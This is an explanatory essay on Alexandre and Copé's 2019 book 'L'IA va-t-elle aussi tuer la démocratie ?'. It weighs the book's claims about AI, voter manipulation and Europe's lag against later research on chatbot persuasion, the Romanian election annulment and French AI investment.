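# Jean-François Copé on whether AI will kill democracy

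## Who is Jean-François Copé, and what kind of book did he co-write?

*L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* is a 2019 French book by Laurent Alexandre and Jean-François Copé. Its title means "Will artificial intelligence (AI) also kill democracy?" Alexandre is a surgeon who became an internet entrepreneur and then a writer on technology. He argues that AI is undermining liberal democracy (government by elected representatives, limited by law, individual rights and independent courts), and he blames politicians. Copé, a conservative politician and former minister, argues that politics must grow stronger to govern the technology.

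The book consists of two separate texts, Alexandre's first and Copé's in reply. The two men do not necessarily agree, and Alexandre's predictions are not Copé's. Their views are easy to confuse because Alexandre is much better known on this subject.

### Copé's career

Copé has been in elected politics since 1995, so the charge against politicians also applies to him. He graduated in 1989 from the École nationale d'administration (ENA), the school that then trained France's senior civil servants, and worked for the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution. In June 1995, at 31, he became mayor of Meaux, a town east of Paris. He entered the National Assembly the same year, lost his seat to a Socialist in 1997 and returned in 2002.

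Copé was spokesman for the conservative governments of Jean-Pierre Raffarin and Dominique de Villepin from 2002 to 2007, and also budget minister from November 2004. He had to give up his post as mayor when he joined the government in 2002, but returned to it in December 2005. Google and Facebook were growing into world powers during those years. Copé never held a technology portfolio, but if French politicians failed to react to the American internet companies, he was in government during part of that failure.

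He then rose through the Union for a Popular Movement (UMP), then the main party of the French right. He led its deputies from 2007, became secretary-general in 2010 and won the party presidency in November 2012 with 50.03% of the members' votes. His opponent, the former prime minister François Fillon, also claimed victory. Copé resigned in 2014 after poor results in the European elections and a scandal over the party's invoices, in which the courts later cleared him.

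In 2012 Copé had seen himself as the right's next presidential candidate, according to *Le bon sens de Jean-François Copé* (2026), an opinion piece by Sylvain Rakotoarison on the French citizen-journalism site AgoraVox. In the November 2016 primary, Copé finished last with 0.3% of the vote, and Fillon won. From 2017 French law no longer let anyone be both a mayor and a member of parliament, and Copé chose to remain mayor of Meaux. Rakotoarison thinks that the end of his presidential hopes made Copé franker and even slightly more likeable. This is one writer's impression, but it fits the circumstances of the book, since in January 2019 Copé had no ministry to defend and no seat in parliament from which to promote a bill.

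He has remained mayor since. France held municipal elections in March 2026, and in November AgoraVox still described him as the current mayor and a member of The Republicans, the party that succeeded the UMP. By then he was on television promoting a newer book, about populists, published in April.

Little in his earlier writing suggests an interest in AI. Between 1990 and 2012 he published a textbook on local government finance, a book about what he learned as a mayor that ENA had not taught him, an attack on the record of the Socialist prime minister Lionel Jospin, a book promising to give up political jargon, and a manifesto for an unapologetic right. He came to AI as a generalist with long experience of how ministries and town halls work. That is a reasonable qualification for replying to Alexandre, because their dispute is at least as much about what governments can do as about what AI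 can do.

### Laurent Alexandre

Alexandre attacks the political class, but he has an insider's education himself. He trained as a urological surgeon and then took degrees at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, at the business school HEC and at ENA. Copé, who answers him, is also an ENA graduate. Alexandre did not pursue a career in administration. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, he did not stay in surgery for long either, and modelled Doctissimo, a French site where the public could read and talk about health, on an American medical website.

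Doctissimo became one of the most visited sites in France. Technologist's *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, an interview with Alexandre from the years before chatbots, dates the site to 1999, while Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014) gives 2000. Most profiles call him the founder, but Aspen France, which has hosted him as a speaker, calls him a co-founder. The Lagardère group bought Doctissimo in 2008 for €139 million, and Alexandre received about half of the money. In 2010 he bought DNAVision, a Belgian company that sequences DNA, and he has invested in various biotechnology and computing firms.

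So he writes about these industries as an investor in them. He is also close to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through science and technology. But he told Technologist that he would rather be "bio-progressive" than "post-humanist" and preferred embryo selection to brain implants.

Alexandre made his name on AI with *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), a 2017 book mainly about education. He argues that society does less to correct inequality in intelligence than any other kind, and he expects AI to make it worse by dividing people into those bright enough to work alongside the machines and those pushed aside in the labour market. He wants schools to use neuroscience and even DNA analysis to tailor teaching to each pupil. He also foresees people raising human intelligence by selecting and genetically modifying embryos and by connecting electronics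 directly to the brain. He told Technologist that he found neither method attractive but expected both to happen.

French media often call Alexandre a *personnalité clivante*, a divisive personality. Olivier Jehin of Agence Europe, reviewing a later edition of *La Guerre des intelligences*, recommended the book and agreed with Alexandre that Europe was far behind in new technologies, but found that he often presented arguments as scientific when they rested on too little data or the wrong data. For example, Alexandre used estimates of the victims of witch hunts and Aztec sacrifices to support his claim that the world has never been so safe. Jehin objected that the genocides of the twentieth century killed far more people than the Aztecs did. His criticism doesn't prove that the book with Copé has the same flaw, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting Alexandre's larger claims,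 particularly those about history and whole civilisations.

### The book and its summary

JC Lattès, the Paris publisher of Alexandre's earlier books on medicine, issued *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* as a paperback on 30 January 2019. A trade bookseller lists it at 150 pages, which is probably too low. The same listing gives a weight of 335 grams and a thickness of 2.2 centimetres. At that thickness, each of the 75 leaves would have to be almost 0.3 millimetres thick, about twice as thick as even bulky book paper. The figure may be a provisional page count, which publishers often supply before a book goes to press.

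The most convenient open source for the contents of both halves of Alexandre and Copé's book is the summary that its publisher, JC Lattès, wrote for booksellers. It is in French and under two hundred words long. Most of it covers Alexandre's half. In the summary, he argues that the internet, once expected to spread democracy, has become a tool of disinformation and police control. Power now lies with Washington and the GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) and with the Chinese Communist Party and the BATX (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi). He also argues that Europe is in danger, France is not reacting, and the politicians are guilty.

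Four sentences cover Copé's reply to Alexandre's worries and "anathemas". His thesis is that politics has to matter more than ever, because it must regulate the power that human beings now have over nature and themselves. He is said to propose precise initiatives at every level on genetic manipulation, embryo selection, AI and the fusion of neuron and transistor. The last sentence is a call to save politics in order to save humanity.

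Embryos come up in this book about democracy because they were part of Alexandre's agenda. In interviews, he had been describing two routes to greater brainpower, genetics and electronics, and both reappear in the list of things Copé wants politics to govern. Judging by the summary, Copé accepts much of Alexandre's picture of what is coming but disputes what politics can do about it. Nothing in the summary suggests that he questioned whether embryo selection or brain implants were urgent matters for a government in 2019.

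The publisher's summary shows the order of the texts, the main claim of each and the range of subjects. But the publisher wrote it to sell the book and had reason to make the quarrel sound sharper. "Anathemas", for example, is the publisher's word for Alexandre's criticisms, and may not be either author's. The summary also omits the reasoning and names none of the precise initiatives it mentions from Copé. Only the full text can show which of Alexandre's accusations he concedes, whom he would put in charge of regulating AI, and whether he wants to act through France, the European Union or some wider body.

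The gap matters more for Copé than for Alexandre, whose interviews and other books cover much of the same ground at length. In the Technologist interview, for instance, Alexandre contrasts GAFA and BATX with a Europe that has no comparable companies, in nearly the same terms as the summary.

### France in January 2019

The book came out about ten weeks after the yellow vest protests began on 17 November 2018. The protests started against a planned rise in fuel taxes and grew into a wider revolt against President Emmanuel Macron and professional politicians. The protesters organised largely through Facebook, outside the parties and unions, and many demanded that citizens be able to call referendums. In mid-January Macron opened a national debate to try to calm the country.

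The book's question of whether democracy would survive was therefore topical for reasons that had little to do with AI. The publisher's summary does not mention the yellow vest movement, and fuel prices and distrust of Paris explain its outbreak better than algorithms do. Still, the protests made both men's positions immediately relevant. Alexandre was accusing politicians of failure while crowds did the same every Saturday on other grounds, and Copé was asking for stronger politics when much of the public wanted less of the politicians it had.

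The government was also considering AI policy. In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to study French and European strategy. Villani and a team of seven spent six months on the study, consulting hundreds of experts and travelling to places including Palo Alto and Beijing. The report, Villani (2018), proposed, among other things, a European data policy, a network of AI research institutes, a supercomputer for researchers, tripling the number of people trained in AI, and audits of AI systems.

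Villani shared part of Alexandre's alarm. He wrote that the countries leading in AI would capture much of the value of the systems they transformed and also control those systems, putting other countries' independence in question. He feared losing what is usually called technological sovereignty, a state's ability to use and govern key technologies without depending on foreign firms or governments. He cited two signs of dependence, an agreement between Microsoft and the French education ministry and the French domestic intelligence service's use of software from the American company Palantir.

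But Villani also thought defeatism was part of the problem. He argued that California's dominance fed the belief that technology could develop in only one way, and that European companies that thought the race was already lost were giving their business to the giants, sometimes at the expense of promising firms at home. Alexandre was telling audiences something close to what those companies believed. When Technologist asked him about politicians like Villani, he said that such initiatives went in the right direction but were too few and too small for the challenge, and that France above all had to find the money to keep its best researchers, such as Yann LeCun, who was working for Facebook. The publisher's line that France "is not reacting" is harsher than what Alexandre said in that interview, and the government had reacted by commissioning a national strategy, whether or not that was enough.

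All these people had in mind an earlier kind of AI than today's. Villani's examples were machine translation, self-driving cars and cancer detection, and he attributed the recent progress to new algorithms, larger sets of data and far more computing power. Alexandre dated the start of the AI era to 2012 and 2013, when a Google program learned to recognise cats from millions of images. Each of these systems did one task and needed a great many examples to learn it. Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Médecin, in an interview about the future of doctors titled *Le médecin de demain doit devenir le patron d'une PME high-tech*, that AI "in 2019" needed mountains of data and would therefore overwhelm human beings first in data-rich fields such as radiology.

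Alexandre told Technologist that anyone was very unlikely to manage without mountains of data before 2030. He placed "strong" AI, meaning machines with self-awareness and projects of their own, some decades away. This need for data explained much of his pessimism about Europe, since the American and Chinese platforms held the data and Europe had no platforms of that size. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost four years after the book. Alexandre then published a new edition of *La Guerre des intelligences* "in the age of ChatGPT". Agence Europe reported that he still called the lack of giant databases Europe's biggest problem in the new edition.

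## How, according to the book, could AI destroy democracy?

Alexandre argues that AI weakens liberal democracy by changing who holds power, who earns well and how fast society changes. According to the publisher's summary of his book with Copé, he describes the web as an ally of the most authoritarian regimes. He also predicts that "cognitive capitalism", his name for an economy built on knowledge, AI and big data, will radically alter the ranking of nations.

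Less than four months after the book came out, Alexandre (2019) made the case more fully in *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie* ("Cognitive capitalism and the assault on democracy"), an article published in French and English by the think tank Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS). In his author's note, he names the book with Copé as his latest, so the article is good evidence of what he was arguing at the time, though not of his wording in the book.

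Copé calls AI a cluster bomb for liberal democracy. Most of the article consists of fourteen short claims about what AI does, without figures or references. The claims describe five kinds of damage.

### Five kinds of damage

Alexandre writes that AI transforms the media and permits radically new ways of manipulating voters. It also lets the digital giants, their clients and the intelligence agencies understand, influence and manipulate people's minds. He then warns of the loss of free will and a "neurotechnological" totalitarian state. Campaigns were already buying targeted advertising on social networks in 2019, so he was partly describing what he saw, but he was forecasting when he wrote that such methods would upset the political balance. He asserts the totalitarian state without explaining how a country would get from targeted advertising to control over brains.

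Alexandre also worries about who owns cyberspace. He calls it the first privatised territory and argues that democratic states lose sovereignty because it belongs to the digital giants. The owners of AI gain political power in what he calls an invisible coup d'état. The main platforms are still privately owned. In *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) write that a handful of American and Chinese firms have disproportionate control over critical technology. They give the example of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in January 2025 ended the company's outside fact-checking in the United States and brought political content back into users' recommendations. His decision changed what a great many people read. But Alexandre doesn't show that this kind of power amounts to a coup.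 Companies can have great influence over public debate without taking over the government, and he doesn't say when influence becomes a takeover.

He also expects AI to divide society by intelligence. It greatly favours people with strong "conceptual intelligence", who can manage the complex world it creates, and it concentrates wealth around the technology firms. Schools, which do not understand AI, push children towards the jobs it threatens most. People who lose out turn against elites and experts, and then to conspiracy theories and populism (politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite). The technology firms' wealth could already be observed, but the job losses were a forecast. The link to populism is the weakest step. Alexandre says that the schools' mistakes will bring France many more yellow vests, but that movement had started over fuel taxes.

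He says the procedures for reaching consensus and passing laws are archaic and laborious, and cannot keep up with so many simultaneous shocks. He believes these shocks, which include embryo selection, genetic modification and the decoding of the brain, also break up the traditional political camps. Parliaments are plainly slow, but to show that they are incapable of regulating AI, he would need examples of laws that came too late to matter.

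Finally, Alexandre argues that AI favours dictatorships. He writes that developers build it almost exclusively from personal behavioural data, so Chinese surveillance provides the best conditions for it. He concludes that authoritarian regimes have an economic and organisational advantage for the first time in modern history, which makes Western democracy a less convincing example to others. He calls China's combination of technology and politics a dazzling success and predicts that "technotatures", his word for authoritarian states that rule through advanced technology, will plan for the long term better than liberal democracies.

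The premise about data was reasonable in 2019 but is much less convincing now. The language models behind today's chatbots learn mostly from text, much of it public, which a state can collect without surveilling its citizens. Even if China is ahead, surveillance may not be the reason.

### The loop and the way out

Alexandre's argument about government pay connects the article's other claims. He writes that only brilliant politicians could regulate AI, but that the populist wave accompanying it leads the public to demand lower pay for ministers and senior officials. The digital giants can then hire the best talent, which weakens the defence of democracy. He implies, but does not state, that weak regulation lets these firms grow richer and more powerful, which increases the inequality and resentment that fed populism.

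This part of his argument is the most interesting but has the least evidence behind it. Technology firms certainly could outbid public employers for researchers such as Yann LeCun, Alexandre's example. But LeCun is a scientist, so his career shows little about whether low pay deters people who would make good ministers or regulators. Villani had gone the other way, from mathematics into parliament. Alexandre's own move from ENA into business fits his theory, but he made it around 2000, long before the populist wave he describes. He also writes only that the public demands pay cuts, which would weaken the state in this way only if governments made them.

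His main remedy is a new political elite that understands technology and thinks long term. He also says capitalism must be reinvented, because taxation, competition law and patent law no longer work in the era of cognitive capitalism. He does not say what should replace them, or how the new elite would get elected by voters he describes as hostile to elites and open to the most outlandish political adventures.

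Alexandre has little faith in education as a solution. He writes that politicians "pretend" to believe that schools and vocational training will bring the population up to the level of AI, although education has never been shown to increase intellectual capacities. He offers no evidence for this broad claim. He proposes investing as much in research on teaching methods as in the fight against cancer, to begin reducing intellectual inequalities. This fits his view that present methods fail, but it is slow. He estimates that saving democracy will take decades, even though he describes the effort as a race against time.

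### A more optimistic view from the industry

Guy Mamou-Mani, a former mathematics teacher who had led Syntec, the employers' association of the French digital industry, published a book in 2019 whose title means "The digital apocalypse will not take place". Deniau's review of it, *L'apocalypse numérique n'aura pas lieu* (2019), appeared on 11 January, before Alexandre and Copé's book was in the shops, so Mamou-Mani was not replying to them in particular. But he disagreed with several of Alexandre's premises.

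He accepted that the change was large, comparing it to the printing press and the steam engine, but argued that digital technology changes the forms of employment without abolishing work. He said his industry was so short of staff that it should create 200,000 jobs by 2022. He wanted schools and continuing training to supply the workers, and he criticised politicians who preached decline.

He also thought that digital tools could renew democracy, and cited an experimental online consultation that drew 20,000 participants and nearly 9,000 contributions. Yet he rejected direct democracy, because he believed that only elected representatives could get beyond the demands of particular groups and reach a common will. He wanted technology to make representative government more open and to give citizens better means of checking the state.

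Mamou-Mani had spent his career in the industry he was defending, and vacancies there are weak evidence of the job prospects of a cashier or a lorry driver. But he did point out that citizens can use the technology too, which Alexandre leaves out.

The economist Yann Algan, whose work Mamou-Mani drew on, later raised a deeper objection. In HEC Paris' *AI Must Be Governed Democratically to Preserve Our Future*, he and the digital specialist Gilles Babinet attribute the crisis of representative democracy to citizens' frustration with political and economic systems that fail to protect them, not to AI. They take the risks of AI seriously, including emotional manipulation and polarisation. But if they are right about the origin of the crisis, there would be plenty of populism to drive Alexandre's loop even without AI, and regulating the technology well would not stop the loop.

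### Can a chatbot change a vote?

Hause Lin and colleagues have since tested Alexandre's claim about the manipulation of voters directly, in experiments during three national election campaigns. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They told the chatbot to be respectful, use facts and acknowledge the other person's views.

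Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

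Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, on policies instead of candidates. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They estimated that a model using every effective technique at once would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

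These large effects support Alexandre's forecast that AI would provide a new instrument of political persuasion, but not his belief that technology firms could manipulate people because they understood their minds. His article appeared among pieces on fake news and microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor messages to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues tested such tailoring by giving some models the user's opinions, and in some versions also their age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a US study, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

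Supplying many factual claims made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told them to be persuasive. But in the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. The inaccuracies did not seem to cause the effect, however, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information.

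Their results also complicate Alexandre's view that a few giants hold the power. They took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model to choose the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. The small model then persuaded people at least as well as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. A political party, a foreign government or a determined group of activists could do the same without a technology company's permission.

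Most of the persuasive effect fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points in written conversations, but this advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of two points could matter in a close election, but only if a great many voters held such conversations, and these participants had agreed to take part in a study. David Rand, a senior author of both the 2025 studies, pointed out that getting people to engage with a political chatbot at all is difficult.

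### AI in real campaigns

The effects have so far been smaller outside the laboratory. Helberger and colleagues judged that generative AI was "perhaps not a game changing technology" in the many elections of 2024. Members of their team also tracked nearly 70,000 Facebook and Instagram posts and advertisements by German parties and candidates in the four weeks before the February 2025 federal election, and found that only 1.4% contained AI-generated visuals. This figure understates overall AI use because it excludes text, which campaigns can produce with a chatbot and which is much harder to detect.

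Some of this small share of content was harmful. Small parties and the far right used AI images more than the established parties did, and the far right often used them to portray minorities as criminals. AI visuals generally drew more engagement than other posts, and only 13% of the AI content carried a label. In the Netherlands, a fake video of party leader Frans Timmermans being arrested prompted death threats against him. Because such fakes exist, politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as artificial.

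Alexandre worried about firms and spies who would use AI to steer voters on purpose. Helberger and colleagues describe how chatbots could also mislead voters who ask them for advice, without anyone intending it. About one in ten Dutch voters said they were likely to ask a chatbot for voting advice, and among those aged 18 to 34 it was 17%. When the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots, over 56% of their recommendations went to two parties, one on the far right and one on the left. Other parties rarely came up, even for users whose views matched their programmes perfectly.

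### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, online manipulation led the Constitutional Court to annul the whole presidential election on 6 December 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November. Citing declassified intelligence documents, the investigative outlet VSquare reported that more than 25,000 TikTok accounts had taken part in a coordinated campaign for him and that his support had risen from 5% to 23% in three weeks.

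Dobrescu (2025) reports in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* that the judges objected to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". They also objected to the misuse of platform algorithms, election material without the legally required markings, and undeclared funding. Georgescu had reported a campaign budget of zero.

But people ran most of the campaign. VSquare describes activists with real accounts who coordinated on Telegram and Discord, and paid influencers who spread the material further. AI mattered mainly through TikTok's recommendation system, which selects the videos that each user sees. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, called the operation a sophisticated campaign to manipulate that algorithm. Alexandre already knew this kind of AI in 2019, and the case is poor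 evidence about chatbots or deepfakes. It supports his point that states have little control over a privately owned cyberspace, but it supports the idea of an "invisible coup" less well because the organisers were outsiders exploiting a platform. However, the Court also found that Georgescu had received preferential treatment on social media.

The Court acted twelve days after the vote, so the law was not too slow either, at least in the sense Alexandre meant. Its haste was a problem, since it had declined to annul the first round only four days earlier. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision extreme and deeply concerning for a state under the rule of law. In 2025 prosecutors charged the campaign's alleged main sponsor with 265 counts of voter bribery. They charged Georgescu with six offences, none connected to the TikTok campaign. Romania voted again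 in May 2025. Over five weeks of monitoring before that vote, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties.

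## Are France and Europe falling behind, as the book warns?

TikTok belonged to a Chinese company when Georgescu's supporters used it, and most of the other platforms and chatbots that European voters use are American. Alexandre warns about this kind of dependence. According to the publisher's summary of his book with Copé, he argues that Europe is in peril between the American tech giants (GAFA) and their Chinese counterparts (BATX), that France is failing to react, and that politicians are to blame.

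These claims need separate evidence because Europe could be far behind even if France had reacted. Business failures could also have contributed, along with political ones.

Alexandre was already making this argument a year before the book, when Miailhe (2018) interviewed him in *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics*. The introduction describes his view of Europe's lag as harsh. In *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, an undated interview in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he again warns of the lag and its grave consequences for future generations. He has found audiences for his views on AI on both left and right. In 2019 he wrote for the progressive FEPS, and in February 2025 he spoke at a colloquium of the nationalist Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025), where Jordan Bardella, then leader of the National Rally, gave the closing speech.

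Copé's view is much harder to establish. There is no readily available interview from 2019 or later in which he says whether Europe has fallen behind or who is to blame. Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, says in its profile of him that he has "a particular interest" in AI, but it cites only the book as evidence. The publisher's summary does not give his view either, so the warning can be attributed only to Alexandre.

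### Why dependence matters for democracy

An economic lag affects democracy through technological sovereignty. Elected representatives can pass laws on AI, but those laws work only if the state can make suppliers obey them. If a country's hospitals, schools and ministries run on foreign AI systems it cannot replace, a supplier can threaten to leave, and the government may weaken the law to keep the service. Elections would still be free, but they would have less influence over the country's laws.

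French senators made a similar argument at the time. In *La stratégie européenne pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Gattolin, Kern and colleagues (2019) wrote that only joint European action could prevent dependence on foreign technologies and the models of society that come with them. Institut Choiseul's *La place de l'Europe dans la course à l'IA* (2024) also warned that Europe risked regulating from a position of weakness.

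Europe depends heavily on foreign technology. A witness at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, in its 2025–26 session cited a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. According to the witness, over 80% of the technologies used in Europe come from outside it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 72% of the European cloud market. In a press supplement from L'Opinion, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, also gives a figure of 80%, but for imports from across the Atlantic. If the witness's figure is right and Asian suppliers account for much of it, the American share must be lower than Mensch says.

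But buyers have power too. The European Union has some 450 million fairly rich consumers, and a company that leaves gives up their money to competitors who stay. American firms have adapted their products to European data protection law for this reason, and the EU is counting on the same incentive with its AI Act. Alexandre's inference is therefore too strong as a general rule, because a state without its own AI industry can enforce rules as long as suppliers would lose more by leaving than by complying.

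It is more convincing for France acting alone, because its market is much smaller, and when a foreign government backs the supplier. The former diplomat Buhler (2026), in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance*, compares Europe's reliance on American digital technology to its reliance on American weapons, and writes that Europeans long accepted both. A company weighs losing European customers, but a government that also protects Europe militarily may care less about those sales.

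In November 2026, a French copyright bill nearly tested whether AI companies would carry out a threat to withdraw models from France. The Darcos bill would create a presumption that AI systems had used protected works, making it easier for authors and publishers to bring claims. The digital industry warned that some models might leave France but did not name any, as Boero (2026) reported in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*. The Assembly was due to consider the bill on 19 November but ran out of time during a day reserved for Socialist proposals, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

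### The gap in 2019

Gattolin and his fellow senators filed their report on 31 January 2019, the day after the book came out, and called the United States the undisputed leader. It had received 71% of AI investment in 2016, and Amazon alone had spent $16 billion on research and innovation in 2017. China had announced investments of €22 billion by 2020 and up to €59 billion by 2025. The European Commission wanted public and private investment in the EU to reach €20 billion a year by 2020.

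The Chinese figures were commitments by a state, whereas the European target, though respectable in size by comparison, mostly reflected what the Commission hoped companies and national governments would do. The Commission itself planned to contribute €1.5 billion from the EU's research budget. The senators complained that the EU was already a "colony" of the digital world and said it must not become one in AI.

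They also noticed that China was weak in processors. It depended on the United States for the most powerful ones, and was trying to get the technology by buying American and European companies.

Later that year, on 26 September, parliament questioned Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), he cited a newspaper estimate that the Chinese government was investing about $13.5 billion over three years. France had budgeted €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022. China was spending about fourteen times as much a year, from an economy about five times as large. France was spending more per inhabitant, but that helps little because a supercomputer or a leading researcher costs the same in a small country as in a large one.

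Both figures are rough. The newspaper's estimate is well below the investments the senators attributed to China, and the French figure includes only new money, so it leaves out the existing public research that Pailhès considered one of France's main strengths.

The hearing also shows that France was setting up four AI institutes, had bought a supercomputer and aimed to double the number of AI doctorates to 500 a year. Nearly half of the budget was for research and more than a quarter for defence. France had gone well beyond commissioning a strategy, so the charge that it reacted on too small a scale is much easier to defend than the charge that it did nothing. Pailhès said that the new research chairs were worth between €250,000 and €1 million per researcher, while the biggest names could get €5 million to €20 million in the United States or Canada. This supports what Alexandre had told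 Technologist, that France did not pay its best scientists enough to keep them.

It is harder to prove that politicians are to blame. Charles-Édouard Bouée, the head of the consultancy Roland Berger, reminded the senators that Europe had produced leading mobile phone makers in Nokia and Ericsson before European firms disappeared from the smartphone market. Governments did not design those phones, but politicians have more responsibility for research budgets and for the tax and pension rules that affect how much capital new companies can raise.

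### Models, money and computing power in 2026

Seven years later, the book's warning has proved more accurate about which countries lead in AI than about which companies do. In a speech on 18 February 2025, reported by SKEMA Publika (2025), the think tank of a French business school, Draghi said that eight of the ten leading language models came from the United States and the other two from China. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best that anyone can download are Chinese. Of the three companies, only Google belongs to the GAFA. Newcomers can evidently catch up with the giants, which is a reason not to treat the race as closed, but Anthropic and OpenAI are also American.

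President Macron acknowledged the lag. "We are not in the race today," he told CNN around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Ataman and Quest, *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says*). He feared that Europe would merely consume AI and lose control over its development. Alexandre's diagnosis is similar, though he would presumably hold Macron partly responsible.

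Mistral is Europe's best-known competitor in AI. L'Opinion put its value at €11.7 billion, almost double its value in June 2024, after an investment from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to manufacture advanced chips. ASML's chief executive denied that he had chosen Mistral for the sake of sovereignty. Mistral is evidence that Europe can build language models, but L'Opinion still found no European equal of OpenAI, Google or China's Baidu.

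France has also promised far more money than in 2019. At the Paris summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment, which Business AM's *L'IA, un enjeu majeur de l'élection présidentielle française de 2027* (2026) describes as a commitment to expand computing power through dozens of data centres. Residents and environmentalists have resisted some of these centres because of the water, electricity and farmland they use. A data centre in France also does not make the country sovereign if a foreign company owns it or supplies everything that runs there.

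On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a further €655 million for AI and a conversational tool for a million public employees, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). The tool could quickly reach a large part of the state, but the funding is small by industry standards. Bruno Retailleau, the presidential candidate of Copé's party, The Republicans, says that four American companies invested $600 billion in the previous year. By his figure, they spend the equivalent of Lecornu's €655 million in less than a day.

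The gap between the two leaders is also very large. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The senators had identified this weakness in 2019.

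Two sites cannot represent two countries, since China may spread its chips over more places. But research spending suggests the same conclusion. Confrontations Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is Leading Us Toward New Bipolar Geopolitics* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which American companies accounted for 62% of the world's corporate digital research and development, Chinese companies for 15% and European ones for less than 10%. By these figures, Europe was closer to China than China was to the United States, although China's share was rising and Europe's was falling.

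The book's picture of two rival blocs therefore makes China look more equal to the United States than it is. Still, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models despite having less computing power. This matters for Europe because it shows that a shortage of chips, though a serious handicap, doesn't necessarily rule out competitive models.

### How the lag became a campaign issue

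Retailleau now makes a case similar to Alexandre's. In *Sur l'IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans*, an interview on the party's website, Retailleau (2026) says that France has two years to act or it will drop out of contention. He argues that nuclear power gave France a means of sovereignty, whereas AI will be sovereignty itself. He accuses those who have governed for the past ten years, a period that includes his own time as interior minister, of talking too much and doing too little.

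He proposes to spend about €25 billion over five years, roughly seventeen times the yearly budget of the 2018 plan, and expects savings in the civil service to pay for part of it. The money would help create a secure French cloud for sensitive data and expand sovereign data centres to 1 gigawatt by 2030 and 4 gigawatts by 2035. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the computing equipment at one American site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts in September 2026. France would reach roughly the size of that site in 2030, not counting foreign-owned centres on its territory.

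He also wants vital infrastructure to keep working even when cut off from the network during an attack. This proposal is more modest and probably more achievable, since a country can prepare for that without building the world's best model. For the most advanced models, he accepts that France will need Europe, and he wants public bodies to buy European first. Although he advocates sovereignty, he says he uses two American products, ChatGPT and Claude, every day, and will soon use one from Mistral.

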